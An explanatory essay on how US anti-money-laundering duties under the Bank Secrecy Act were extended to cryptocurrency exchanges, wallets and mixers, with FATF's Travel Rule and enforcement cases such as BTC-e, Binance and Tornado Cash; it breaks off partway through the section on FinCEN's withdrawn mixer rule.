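# Extending Bank Secrecy Act rules to cryptocurrency, and what it suggests for regulating cloud and AI model providers

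## How bank reporting duties reached cryptocurrency exchanges, 1970 to 2018

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 US law, requires financial institutions to keep records, run anti-money-laundering programs and report certain transactions to the Treasury. In 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the law, announced that businesses exchanging cryptocurrency had the same duties as money-wiring services. Since 2021 US officials have tried to require similar customer checks from companies that rent out computing power for AI. These proposals depend on whether duties written for banks can be moved to a new kind of intermediary, and cryptocurrency offers more than a decade of evidence on that question.

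When a customer sends money through a bank, the bank updates the balances in its own ledger and knows whose they are. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, has no central record-keeper, and FinCEN describes value as moving "between parties without an intermediary". Hughes and Middlebrook (2014), in *Regulating Cryptocurrencies in the United States*, describe a network of participants who together maintain one database of valid coins. The owner of a coin signs a transfer with a secret key. Participants known as miners then verify the transfer by heavy computation and earn new bitcoins for the work. The public record shows addresses, which are strings of characters, but no names, so anyone can follow coins between addresses but may struggle to link an address to a person.

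A law that gives duties to intermediaries could in practice reach cryptocurrency only through exchanges, since the technology otherwise seemed to have no intermediaries. As Hughes and Middlebrook note, a person who wants bitcoins must either mine them or buy them on an exchange, and an exchange is a company with customers and bank accounts.

### What a money transmitter must do

The BSA category that came to matter for cryptocurrency exchanges was the money transmitter, a business such as Western Union that accepts value from one person and passes it to another person or place. Money transmitters are one kind of money services business (MSB), a group that also includes check cashers and sellers of traveler's checks. Other kinds of MSB generally fall under the rules only if they handle more than $1,000 for any one person in a day. FinCEN's *Definitions and Other Regulations Relating to Money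 Services Businesses* (2011) sets no such threshold for money transmitters.

FinCEN's *Statement of Facts and Violations* (2015), from its first cryptocurrency case, sets out the duties. The business must register with FinCEN and renew the registration every two years, and operating without it is a federal crime. The business must also write and maintain an anti-money-laundering program, whether or not it has registered. At a minimum, the program needs internal policies and controls, a person responsible for day-to-day compliance, staff training that covers how to detect suspicious transactions, and an independent review.

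The program includes a duty called know your customer (KYC). A business must verify who a customer is and understand what the customer is doing well enough to judge the risk. For transfers of $3,000 or more, a record-keeping rule requires the sender's transmitter to obtain, verify and keep set information about the sender, and the business that pays out must do the same for the recipient. The Travel Rule, which has the same threshold, requires the information to accompany the transfer to the next institution. This rule became prominent for cryptocurrency in 2019.

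The remaining duty is to report. A suspicious activity report is a confidential filing to FinCEN that the firm may not disclose to the customer. A money transmitter must file one when a transaction involves at least $2,000 and the firm knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime or that the customer is hiding its source, splitting up payments to stay under a threshold, or moving money for no apparent lawful purpose. Attempted transactions count, so a firm that turns a customer away may still have to file a report. Firms must also file a separate currency transaction report for physical cash above $10,000, which matters less to exchanges that take payment by wire.

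Banks have obligations similar in kind to those of money transmitters, but the details differ. Banks do not register with FinCEN. Congress required money services businesses to register because, as FinCEN (1999) recounted, it had found them "largely unregulated" and a frequent channel for criminal proceeds, whereas banks already have a charter and a supervisor. A bank's general threshold for suspicious activity reports is higher, at $5,000. Its identity rule is stricter: since 2003 a bank has had to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from each individual who opens an account, regardless of the amount. Money transmitters have no equivalent rule for opening accounts, and their identity checks rest on the risk-based program and the $3,000 record rule. The Internal Revenue Service examines money transmitters, while the banking agencies examine banks. Regulators extended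 the money transmitter rules to cryptocurrency, and these are looser than the rules for banks.

### The 2011 definition

FinCEN could regulate cryptocurrency exchanges under an existing category, money transmitters. Its 2011 rule defined money transmission as accepting "currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and transmitting it to another location or person by any means. FinCEN included the phrase about substitutes to cover stored value, such as prepaid cards, and other currency equivalents. Because the definition covered the transmission of value, it also included hawalas, informal networks that pay out money in one place against money received in another. FinCEN worded the rest of the definition to make evasion difficult. It applies even if a firm sends on a different form of value from the one it received, or sends the value before receiving it.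 It also depends on what a firm does, regardless of whether the firm has a license or makes a profit.

The rule was proposed in May 2009, four months after the Bitcoin network started. The proposal drew 25 comment letters, about half of them on stored value, and probably few of the writers were thinking of cryptocurrency.

The same rule extended the law to firms operating from abroad. The old definition had covered agents, branches and offices "within the United States". The new one covered a person "wherever located" who does business wholly or in substantial part in the country. FinCEN reasoned that the internet let foreign firms serve Americans from abroad, and that exempting them would be unfair to domestic competitors as well as dangerous. A foreign firm could be covered if customers in the United States sent or received money through it, but not merely because it had a US bank account.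 A covered firm would have to register, meet the same duties for its US business, and name someone in the United States to accept legal papers. Two commenters doubted that policing foreign firms was practical. FinCEN conceded that it "may present challenges" but adopted the change anyway.

### Users, exchangers and administrators

On March 18, 2013, FinCEN (2013) published guidance applying this definition to "convertible" virtual currency, which has an equivalent value in real money or acts as a substitute for it. A person's duties depend on which of three roles they play.

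A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. Someone who buys or mines bitcoins and spends them on a laptop, for example, is a user. Users have no registration, reporting or record-keeping duties, because paying for one's own purchases is not a money transmission service.

An exchanger is in the business of swapping virtual currency for real money or for other virtual currency, as when a company sells bitcoins to a customer for dollars. An exchanger is a money transmitter if it accepts and transmits virtual currency, or if it buys or sells virtual currency "for any reason". Even a sale in which the customer is the only other party counts as transmission. For currencies with a central operator, FinCEN explained that the exchanger moves value from the customer's bank account to the customer's virtual currency account, which is "another location" even if the same person holds both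 accounts. The exemption for firms that move money in the course of selling something else does not cover a firm whose only service is moving money.

An administrator issues a virtual currency and has the authority to redeem it, or take it out of circulation. Liberty Reserve, a Costa Rican service that ran its own currency on its own central ledger, fits this definition. An administrator is a money transmitter to the extent that it lets customers transfer value. Bitcoin has no administrator. Van Valkenburgh (2017) observed in *The Bank Secrecy Act, Cryptocurrencies, and New Tokens*, a report for the advocacy group Coin Center, that the developer of a decentralized coin can sell units of it but has no power to take them back. Under the guidance, whether someone dealing in cryptocurrency was a money transmitter therefore depended on whether they were a user or an exchanger.

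### Interpretation or new law

FinCEN did all this in a six-page document, without a new statute and without first publishing a proposal for comment. Perkins Coie's law firm note *New FinCEN Guidance Changes Regulatory Landscape* objected, as its title suggests, that the guidance changed the rules. The firm's lawyers had thought that the rules on prepaid access appeared to govern many virtual currencies, and the guidance ruled that out. A trade association raised the complaint again when FinCEN issued further guidance in 2019. The Chamber of Digital Commerce's *Comment Letter to FinCEN Guidance* objected that the bureau "claims simply to consolidate current guidance, rulings, and interpretations".

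FinCEN answered that it had changed nothing. Its press release presented the guidance as a reply to questions from financial institutions, law enforcement and regulators. FinCEN wrote that the existing definition "does not differentiate between real currencies and convertible virtual currencies". That definition had gone through public comment, even if the commenters were thinking of prepaid cards.

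This answer is well supported for ordinary exchanges. Van Valkenburgh, whose organization had strong reason to resist it, accepted that "virtual currency" was a new term for an activity the regulations already covered. The report found no real dispute about exchanges that hold customers' coins while trading for them, and the major American ones had registered.

The answer is weaker outside that central case. Someone who bought bitcoins as an investment was neither in the exchange business nor buying goods or services, and so fitted neither definition. FinCEN dealt with this in a 2014 ruling that treated a company investing for its own account as a user, and added that producing and distributing software is not in itself money transmission. FinCEN had also said that its prepaid access rules cover only "funds", and that virtual currency is not funds. FinTech Futures' *Ensuring a Level Playing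 Field for Federal Virtual Currency Regulation* describes this as hard to reconcile with later rulings, in which the bureau tested virtual currency businesses against an exemption from the transmitter rules that is worded in terms of funds. A comment period might have revealed such problems before companies had to write in about them one at a time. Van Valkenburgh argued that FinCEN would need a formal rule, rather than further interpretation, to regulate some developers selling their own new tokens.

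FinCEN could move fast because its regulations already described, in general terms, an activity that cryptocurrency exchanges performed. Officials had no comparable definition to apply when they turned to cloud computing.

### The first cases, at home and abroad

The first cryptocurrency business to be penalized was Ripple Labs, a San Francisco company, in May 2015. It had sold its own currency, XRP, without registering. In April 2013, the month after the guidance, it sold about $1.3 million worth, with no compliance officer, no training and no independent review. A subsidiary, XRP II, took over the selling that August and registered in September. According to FinCEN, XRP II did not write an anti-money-laundering program until about seven weeks after its first sales. It hired a compliance officer in January 2014 and made its first risk assessment in March.

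According to that account, XRP II was negotiating a sale of about $250,000 in September 2013 and sent the buyer a know-your-customer (KYC) form. The buyer replied that another source did not "require anywhere near as much paperwork", and within hours XRP II agreed to sell without the form. Public records showed that the buyer, an investor in Ripple Labs, had a federal felony conviction for dealing in explosives. Two months later the firm refused a $32,000 purchase because it doubted where an overseas customer's money came from. The refusal protected the firm, but investigators learned nothing from it because the firm filed no suspicious activity report.

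The companies admitted the facts and the violations, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2015). FinCEN fined them $700,000 and credited toward that the $450,000 they forfeited to settle possible criminal charges. JD Supra reported that they also promised to register, run a proper compliance program and search their past transactions for signs of crime. That was enough for a company with an American office and American investors. The case left unclear whether selling coins counted as investing or exchanging, a point Van Valkenburgh pressed. Ripple Labs had been selling its own coins, much as an investor might under the 2014 ruling, and the settlement set no precedent. WilmerHale's *In Warning to Bitcoin and Other Virtual Currency Businesses* described a hurdle for startups unsure whether rules for brick-and-mortar businesses applied to them.

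BTC-e, founded in 2011, grew into one of the largest exchanges in the world. FinCEN found that it asked customers only for a username, a password and an e-mail address. Users discussed crime openly in its chat, and its support staff gave advice on handling money from online drug markets. More than 300,000 bitcoins traceable to the theft from Mt. Gox, another exchange, passed through it. FDIC OIG's *Russian National And Bitcoin Exchange Charged In 21-Count Indictment* (2017) reports that BTC-e claimed on its website to be located in Bulgaria and subject to the laws of Cyprus, while prosecutors alleged that it was based in the Seychelles and that its web domains were registered to shell companies in several other countries.

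In July 2017 Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian whom US prosecutors accused of operating BTC-e, and US authorities seized the exchange. The indictment charged both with running an unlicensed money services business (MSB) and conspiring to launder money. It also included 17 counts of money laundering and two of unlawful monetary transactions. FinCEN fined the exchange $110,003,314 and Vinnik $12 million, in its first action against a foreign-located MSB. The exchange's fine was then the second largest FinCEN had imposed on any MSB (CM Trade Law, *FinCEN's Action Against BTC-e*, 2017).

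The 2011 rule had made BTC-e's duties clear enough, but they had no visible effect on how it did business in the four years between the guidance and Vinnik's arrest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BTC-e Operator Pleads Guilty To Money Laundering Conspiracy* says the exchange processed over $9 billion in transactions for more than a million users before it closed. Seizure and arrest stopped it, and the arrest depended on Vinnik being in a country willing to cooperate. The fine was harder to enforce, and two years later the government was still suing to recover it, as The Block's *U.S. sues crypto exchange BTC-e and owner Alexander Vinnik for $100 million* (2019) reported. Vinnik pleaded guilty in May 2024. In February 2025, before he was sentenced, the United States returned him to Russia in exchange for an imprisoned American teacher. According to CBS News' *U.S. to send cybercriminal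 Alexander Vinnik to Russia in prisoner swap*, the White House told reporters that he had forfeited more than $100 million. After BTC-e closed, U.S. enforcement against Binance, a larger offshore exchange, tested whether the United States could also change how a foreign firm behaved while it stayed in business.

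## The 2019 rules on wallets, mixers and transfers between exchanges

The 2013 guidance divided people into users, exchangers and administrators. By 2019 many companies did not fit neatly into any of these roles. Some sold software for storing coins, some held one of several keys to a customer's coins, and some offered to hide where coins had come from. On May 9, 2019, FinCEN published guidance that covered such business models one at a time. Six weeks later the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and reviews countries against them, told governments how to regulate cryptocurrency businesses, including by making them pass customers' names to one another. FATF wanted similar firms to have similar duties in every country, so that customers could not escape the rules by using an exchange abroad.

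### Who controls the coins

A cryptocurrency wallet holds the secret keys needed to move coins. A wallet provider is more like a bank than a maker of purses if it can use its customers' keys to move their coins.

FinCEN gave four factors for deciding whether a wallet provider is a money transmitter: who owns the value, where it is, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the provider has "total independent control" over the value. *FinCEN Publishes Guidance Pertaining to Certain Business Models Involving Convertible Virtual Currencies*, a note by the law firm Katten, observed that FinCEN did not indicate whether any factor weighs more than the others.

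With a hosted wallet, such as an ordinary account at a large exchange, the company holds the keys. It may pool many customers' coins and track each person's share in its own books. The customer owns the value but has to instruct the company to transfer it. FinCEN considered the company to have total independent control of the value, even though its contract with the customer allows it to move coins only when the customer asks. The company is a money transmitter and has all the duties of one.

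An unhosted wallet is software on the owner's phone, computer or other device. The owner alone has the key and deals with the network directly. The company that wrote the software cannot move or freeze the coins and may not know who its users are. The company is not a money transmitter, and neither is an owner who uses the wallet to buy things for themselves. Someone who uses the same software to move money for other people as a business is a money transmitter.

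Multiple-signature wallets require more than one key to make a transfer. Typically the customer has one key and the provider another. The customer signs a request, and the provider checks it and adds its own signature. This protects the customer if a thief steals one key. The provider can refuse to sign but cannot take the coins, so FinCEN concluded that the provider lacks total independent control and is not a money transmitter. FinCEN wrote that the provider would be a money transmitter, whatever it called itself, if it recorded the coins in its own accounts, if the customer could reach the payment system only through the provider, or if the provider could move the coins alone.

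This partly answers Katten's point. The customer owns the value in all three kinds of wallet, so ownership does not distinguish them. The other factors usually lead to the same result, because a company with full control of the keys also stands between the customer and the network. FinCEN applied similar reasoning to trading platforms. A platform that buys coins from the seller and resells them to the buyer is a money transmitter, but a website where buyers and sellers post offers and settle between themselves is not.

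### Running a mixer and writing mixing software

Suppose ten people each send one bitcoin to a mixer, and the operator pays each of them one bitcoin, less a fee, from the pooled coins. Anyone reading the public record can see ten payments in and ten out but cannot easily match them. FinCEN treated the operator of such a service as a money transmitter because it accepts and transmits value, even though it hides the source of the coins. A mixer that followed the rules would have to register, know its customers and report suspicious activity. It could still hide its customers' payments from the public, but not from investigators with a legal right to its records.

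FinCEN does not treat a person who only supplies mixing software as a money transmitter. Some of these programs let a group of users combine their payments into one joint transaction without handing their coins to anyone. FinCEN's 2011 rule exempts those who merely provide the "delivery, communication, or network access services" that money transmitters use. FinCEN reasoned that suppliers of tools, including anonymizing software, are engaged in trade, not money transmission.

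The distinction is harder to apply to programs that run on a blockchain and can receive and pay out coins without an operator. FinCEN wrote that a developer does not become a money transmitter just by creating such a program, but does become one by using or deploying it to transmit money. It did not explain in detail how to treat a developer who publishes a program and then gives up the power to change it. This became a practical problem with Tornado Cash, a mixing program whose developers US authorities later prosecuted.

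AI has a similar division between companies that run a model for customers and those that publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. FATF (2026) warned that criminals could run open-weight models on their own hardware to bypass the safeguards of commercial AI platforms.

### FATF's standard for other countries

FATF publishes recommendations but cannot make law. Its members and regional partner bodies review how well each country follows the recommendations, and a poor review can make foreign banks wary of doing business in that country. FATF extended Recommendation 15 to cryptocurrency in October 2018 and adopted the detailed requirements in June 2019.

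The standard applies to virtual asset service providers. These are businesses that do at least one of the following for other people:

- exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money
- exchange one cryptocurrency for another
- transfer cryptocurrency
- keep or administer cryptocurrency, or the keys that control it
- provide financial services connected with the sale of a new coin

Countries must license or register these firms, supervise them, and require them to check customers and report suspicious transactions.

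FATF's definition is wider than the American category in some cases. FinCEN's test excludes a provider that holds one of the two keys needed for a transfer. Under FATF's 2021 guidance, a firm may have control even when a transfer needs several parties' keys, depending on how much influence it has over the coins.

FATF also applies its standards to people who have control or sufficient influence over decentralized finance (DeFi) arrangements, which are trading and lending services that run as programs on a blockchain. The standards apply even if those people are hard to identify, but not if the arrangement is truly decentralized. Few countries have applied this distinction. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi arrangement in their territory that qualified as a service provider, and only two had licensed or registered one.

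The Travel Rule, which FATF adapted from its existing requirements for wire transfers, required more new systems than any other part of the standard. The sending firm must obtain the sender's name, account number or wallet address, and one further identifying detail: a physical address, a national identity number, a customer number, or a date and place of birth. It must also obtain the recipient's name and account number or wallet address, and pass all this information to the receiving firm "immediately and securely". Both firms must keep the information for the authorities.

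FATF allows countries to set a threshold of up to 1,000 dollars or euros. Below that, the names and wallet addresses must still accompany the transfer, but firms need not verify them unless something looks suspicious. The US threshold is $3,000, and firms don't have to send any information with transfers below it. The European Union applies its version of the rule to transfers of any size between service providers.

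In October 2020 FinCEN proposed cutting the US threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, and joined the Federal Reserve in proposing the same cut for the related record-keeping rule. The agencies argued in the Federal Register (2020) that terrorist financiers and drug traffickers were using small cross-border payments. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), they received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the change would impose costs on smaller institutions and might push people sending money to relatives abroad toward less supervised services. The agencies withdrew the proposal on November 9, 2026.

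The withdrawn proposal would also have amended the rules so that "money" explicitly included cryptocurrency. FinCEN had already said in its 2019 guidance that the Travel Rule covers cryptocurrency transfers, so the duty remains. But it still depends on FinCEN's interpretation of a rule written in 1995 for wire transfers.

### A $5,000 transfer

Suppose Ana and Ben have accounts at different American exchanges, and Ana sends Ben bitcoin worth $5,000, which is above both thresholds. The table shows how the US rules apply to this transfer and to the same payment sent to a wallet on Ben's phone.

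| | Ben has an account at an exchange | Ben has an unhosted wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's exchange collects and keeps | Ana's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions, and the identity of Ben's exchange. If Ana supplies them, also Ben's name, address and account number | The same details about Ana and the payment, and whatever Ana supplies about Ben. There is no receiving exchange to identify |
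| Ana's exchange sends | These details to Ben's exchange | Nothing, because the duty is to inform another financial institution |
| The receiving side keeps | Ben's exchange keeps the payment order or a copy | Ben has no duty to keep anything |

The record-keeping rule requires Ana's exchange to verify her identity only if she places the order in person and is not an established customer. An online exchange does most of its identity checks when a customer opens an account, as part of its anti-money-laundering program. The transfer is large enough that both exchanges must consider whether to file a suspicious activity report.

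FATF's standard is stricter about identifying Ben. Ana's exchange must obtain his name even if Ana doesn't volunteer it, and Ben's exchange must check that the name matches its own customer. If Ben uses an unhosted wallet, Ana's exchange should still ask her for his name, although it has no other exchange to send the name to and may be unable to check it. In 2020, FinCEN proposed requiring more information about larger transfers of this kind, but it withdrew the proposal in October (FinCEN, 2026).

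Ana could also keep the two exchanges from sharing names by sending the $5,000 to a private wallet and paying Ben's exchange from there. The record at her exchange would then end at a wallet address, and the record at Ben's would begin at one. The public blockchain would still link the two records, so investigators who obtained both firms' files could reconstruct the payment. But they would have to notice it first, and neither exchange could have screened both names before the money moved.

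Splitting the payment into two transfers of $2,500 would put each one below the US threshold but above FATF's. An American exchange that noticed the pattern might have to file a suspicious activity report, but it would not have to send Ana's name with either transfer.

### Sending names alongside coins

Banks had an easier task when the Travel Rule took effect for them in the 1990s. They already sent each other payment instructions, so they could add the customer's details to the same message. An account number also came with the name of a bank. Bitcoin transfers are public, so including customers' names would publish them. A bitcoin address also does not show whether an exchange or a private individual controls it.

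Exchanges therefore had to build a second channel for this information. Details vary between systems, but a transfer goes roughly as follows. Ana enters the destination address and says which exchange Ben uses. Ana's exchange asks Ben's exchange whether the address belongs to one of its customers. If it does, Ana's exchange encrypts the required information and sends it over. Ben's exchange compares the name with its own records and screens Ana against sanctions lists. Ana's exchange releases the coins only after these checks, because nobody can reverse a bitcoin transfer once the network has confirmed it.

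In 2020 an industry group published a common data format, IVMS 101, so that firms would record names and addresses in the same way. Firms still had no common network for sending this data. Coinbase and other American firms launched a network called TRUST in 2022, while banks, software companies and exchanges elsewhere developed several others. When South Korea's rule took effect in March 2022, its main exchanges were divided between two systems that could not at first communicate with each other. An exchange with customers around the world may have to join several networks, and it still needs a way to handle firms that belong to none.

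Exchanges in countries without the rule are the larger difficulty. FATF has called this the "sunrise issue" because the rule starts in different countries at different times. If Ben's exchange is in one of those countries, it doesn't have to answer questions, accept the data or protect it. Ana's exchange can refuse the transfer and perhaps lose her as a customer, or send the coins and hope that its regulator accepts the explanation. If it also sends Ana's home address to a firm with weak security, the address could leak.

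The rule works only if the exchanges at both ends of a transfer comply. If half of all exchanges complied and customers sent money between them at random, only a quarter of transfers would be covered. Exchanges also save money by ignoring the rule. FATF reported in 2026 that exchanges in weakly supervised countries were using their lower compliance costs to charge lower prices, which puts complying firms at a disadvantage.

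### Adoption and enforcement

According to FATF's seventh progress report, published in July 2026, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed a law to implement the Travel Rule, up from 85 of 117 (73%) in 2025 and 35 of 90 (39%) in 2023. Only six more jurisdictions reported having a law than in 2025, and the percentage rose partly because the total fell from 117 to 109.

The 109 also leave out much of the world. FATF sent its survey to 205 jurisdictions, of which 147 replied, and assumed that the other 58 had made no progress. It did not ask every respondent about the Travel Rule, since some had yet to decide whether to allow cryptocurrency businesses. The 91 jurisdictions with laws are 44% of the 205, although countries that ban these businesses have less need for a Travel Rule.

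Coverage is better when measured by where trading happens. FATF publishes a table of its members and other jurisdictions with large cryptocurrency sectors. The 69 jurisdictions in it account for about 97% of the global market. Fifty-five reported having a Travel Rule law, and six prohibit cryptocurrency businesses outright. Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand were still passing a Travel Rule law, and Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam had none. The Seychelles, where US prosecutors alleged that BTC-e was based, now reports having a Travel Rule law.

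Governments supplied these survey answers, and FATF did not verify them. The results of its formal country reviews are less encouraging, with 43 of 149 jurisdictions meeting or mostly meeting the criterion on preventive measures, which includes the Travel Rule. Some of those reviews date from 2020 or 2021 and do not reflect later laws. The criterion also covers customer checks and other duties, so a country can fall short for reasons unrelated to the Travel Rule.

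Most governments with a Travel Rule law have not enforced it. Of 91 such jurisdictions, 55 (60%) had not issued a finding or directive, or taken any enforcement or other supervisory action, focused on Travel Rule compliance. FATF's summary gives this share as "almost half", which is lower than the count in the body of its report. Supervision of cryptocurrency businesses in general was more common. Of the 95 jurisdictions that require these businesses to have a license or registration, 77 said they had inspected them and 67 had taken some kind of enforcement or administrative action against them.

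FATF says the gap probably exists because many of the laws are new and supervisors are still working out how to apply them. It adds that some may have cases in progress or may be helping firms fix problems without formal action. New laws can explain only part of the gap, since 65 jurisdictions already reported having such a law in 2024 and only 36 had acted on theirs by 2026.

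## Offshore exchanges, mixers and unhosted wallets, 2020 to 2026

The United States enforced its cryptocurrency rules more heavily than most governments did, and its largest case was against Binance. The exchange opened in July 2017, thirteen days before FinCEN fined BTC-e. By 2022 it handled roughly 60% of coin trading on company-run exchanges. It never registered with FinCEN, although it had more than a million American customers and over 100 staff in the United States. The fullest account is FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023). Binance admitted only the facts that also appeared in its criminal plea and neither admitted nor denied the rest, but much of the order quotes the company's own messages.

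### How Binance kept its American customers

For two years Binance did nothing to keep Americans off its main site. From the summer of 2019 it flagged visitors with American internet addresses, but let them in if they certified that they were not US persons. When a state regulator questioned it that August, Binance claimed that it blocked such visitors.

Binance gave its biggest customers more help. Traders in its VIP program produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue in 2019, and American VIPs at times accounted for 15 to 20% of its transaction fees. Staff asked some American VIPs for new identity documents in the name of an offshore company and encouraged others to disguise their location. "On the surface we cannot be seen to have US users," the chief compliance officer wrote in 2020. Later that year a manager had the country label on these accounts changed, after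 which the finance department's reports no longer listed the United States and showed about the same share of users as "unknown".

In 2019 Binance also launched a separate American exchange, Binance.US, which did register. A presentation to senior managers the year before had suggested that an American company could attract regulators' attention and absorb the penalties. Managers told the presentation's author that they rejected the approach. After the launch, though, the compliance chief said that regulators could now punish the American company for the main site's past, and the finance chief replied that this had been "one of the purposes" of having it.

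Binance had little idea who many of its customers were. Until August 2021, anyone could open an account with only an e-mail address and withdraw up to two bitcoins a day, at times worth more than $130,000. By its own count, Binance had not identified four in five of its American users. Some large customers were brokers who let their own clients trade through sub-accounts, and until the end of 2021 Binance did not ask these brokers to confirm that they checked those clients. Its first independent review, in March 2020, covered 31 accounts and tested no transactions.

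Binance had filed no suspicious activity reports, although FinCEN identified well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that it should have reported. According to the Treasury's announcement, published by the IRS, Binance's compliance chief told staff that not filing reports was the chief executive's policy.

Earlier enforcement cases did little to deter Binance. Soon after the BTC-e fine, an outside contractor briefed Binance's compliance chief on the similarities between the two exchanges, yet Binance kept opening accounts without identity checks for about four more years. FinCEN also said that Binance reportedly became a major destination for ransomware payments after the action against BTC-e. In October 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, charged another offshore exchange, BitMEX. Binance's compliance chief wrote that the case had made management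 "more cautious", but approved an exemption for a large American trading firm the same day.

### The settlement and what followed

Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion in criminal penalties and forfeiture, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Understanding the DOJ's Groundbreaking $4.3B Settlement with Foreign Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance.com* (2023). FinCEN set a penalty of $3.4 billion, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, set one of $968 million. The agencies credited some payments toward one another's penalties, so the total was less than the sum of these figures.

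The settlement also required Binance to leave the American market completely, stop allowing anonymous sub-accounts and search its past transactions for activity it should have reported. Binance stopped trading monero, a coin designed to hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. FinCEN required an independent monitor to supervise the company for five years. Reed Smith's *Binance and founder Changpeng Zhao plead guilty* explains that the monitor gives the Treasury access to Binance's books, records and systems. Without a monitor, the government could not easily inspect a foreign company like Binance.

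Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and chief executive, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. He resigned, paid a $50 million fine and served four months in prison in 2024. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, and the White House described the prosecution as part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency. The pardon did not cover the company, and Daodu (2026) reported in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* that Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor in September 2026.

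By then the Justice Department was examining Binance again. Bonk's *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto* (2026) reported the department's allegation that companies had used the exchange to move that sum to Iran. Prosecutors in Manhattan asked to seize from Binance $61 million that they linked to black-market sales of Iranian oil. They are investigating whether the exchange broke sanctions by failing to block certain transactions, and the department is reviewing whether Binance has kept to the 2023 settlement. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from October, noted that nobody had accused Binance or its employees of wrongdoing and that the investigation could end without charges. Binance said it was strengthening its controls and would cooperate.

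Senate Democrats had already asked the Treasury and the Justice Department how they were overseeing Binance, citing reports of Iranian sanctions evasion and of the company's ties to members of the Trump administration (Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*).

BitMEX and OKX, another large offshore exchange, both officially excluded Americans but continued to serve them. BitMEX settled with FinCEN and the CFTC for $100 million in August 2021, over failures that included having no anti-money-laundering program and filing no suspicious activity reports. President Trump pardoned its founders in March 2025. OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 to running an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $500 million. Prosecutors said an OKX employee had advised an American customer to give a false nationality.

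These cases show that US authorities could enforce the law against large offshore exchanges, but slowly. Binance operated for more than six years before it settled, and OKX for longer. Both wanted to stay in business, which gave prosecutors leverage. Prosecutors lacked that leverage over an exchange like BTC-e, which they could shut down but had difficulty collecting money from.

### Tornado Cash and Bitcoin Fog

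Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address. To withdraw, the user provides a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the core programs.

OFAC sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, barring Americans from using it. OFAC said that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization. Critics objected that $7 billion was roughly everything that had ever passed through the mixer, including lawful money. The mixer's programs kept running after the sanctions because no company could turn them off.

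Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favor. The sanctions law allows the government to block foreign "property", but the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them. It suggested that Congress could update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

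Prosecutors took a different approach and charged Tornado Cash's developers. Roman Storm, a co-founder living in Washington State, went on trial in New York in July 2025. The government argued that Storm ran a business, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Storm and the other two founders built the core features, paid for important infrastructure, advertised the service and made more than $12 million. Prosecutors also said Storm knew criminals had moved more than $1 billion through the service, and kept it going after the FBI publicly linked one large theft to the Lazarus Group.

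In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the other two charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions.

The verdict did not decide whether Tornado Cash had to register with FinCEN, because prosecutors dropped that theory before the trial. They relied instead on Storm's knowledge, since the same criminal statute also covers businesses that transmit money they know comes from crime. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that "writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime". The official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind where software was truly decentralized and no third party controlled users' assets.

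Even the conviction may be overturned, because Storm asked for an acquittal in September 2025 and the judge had not ruled by October 2026. His lawyers cite a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. That was a civil copyright case, so it does not settle what a criminal statute on knowingly transmitting money requires. Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two unresolved charges, which could bring up to 40 years in prison. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives the new trial date as April 26, 2027.

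Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, was an easier case than Storm's, where the main dispute was whether anyone was transmitting money at all. Bitcoin Fog's operator handled customers' bitcoins, so it clearly fitted FinCEN's description of a money transmitter. In March 2024 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted Roman Sterlingov of running it, on charges that included money laundering and operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years. The main dispute was over who ran the service. Sterlingov denied being the operator and challenged the software used to trace the coins. An appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026.

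### The withdrawn rule on mixers

FinCEN also tried to learn about mixing from exchanges that handled funds before or after they were mixed. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing*, published in October 2023, would have required American exchanges to report any transaction that they knew or suspected involved mixing with a foreign connection, along with the customer's identity and the wallet addresses. The proposal relied on a power that Congress gave the Treasury after the September 11 attacks to impose special duties in response to foreign money laundering threats. It would not have banned mixing or required anything of the mixers.

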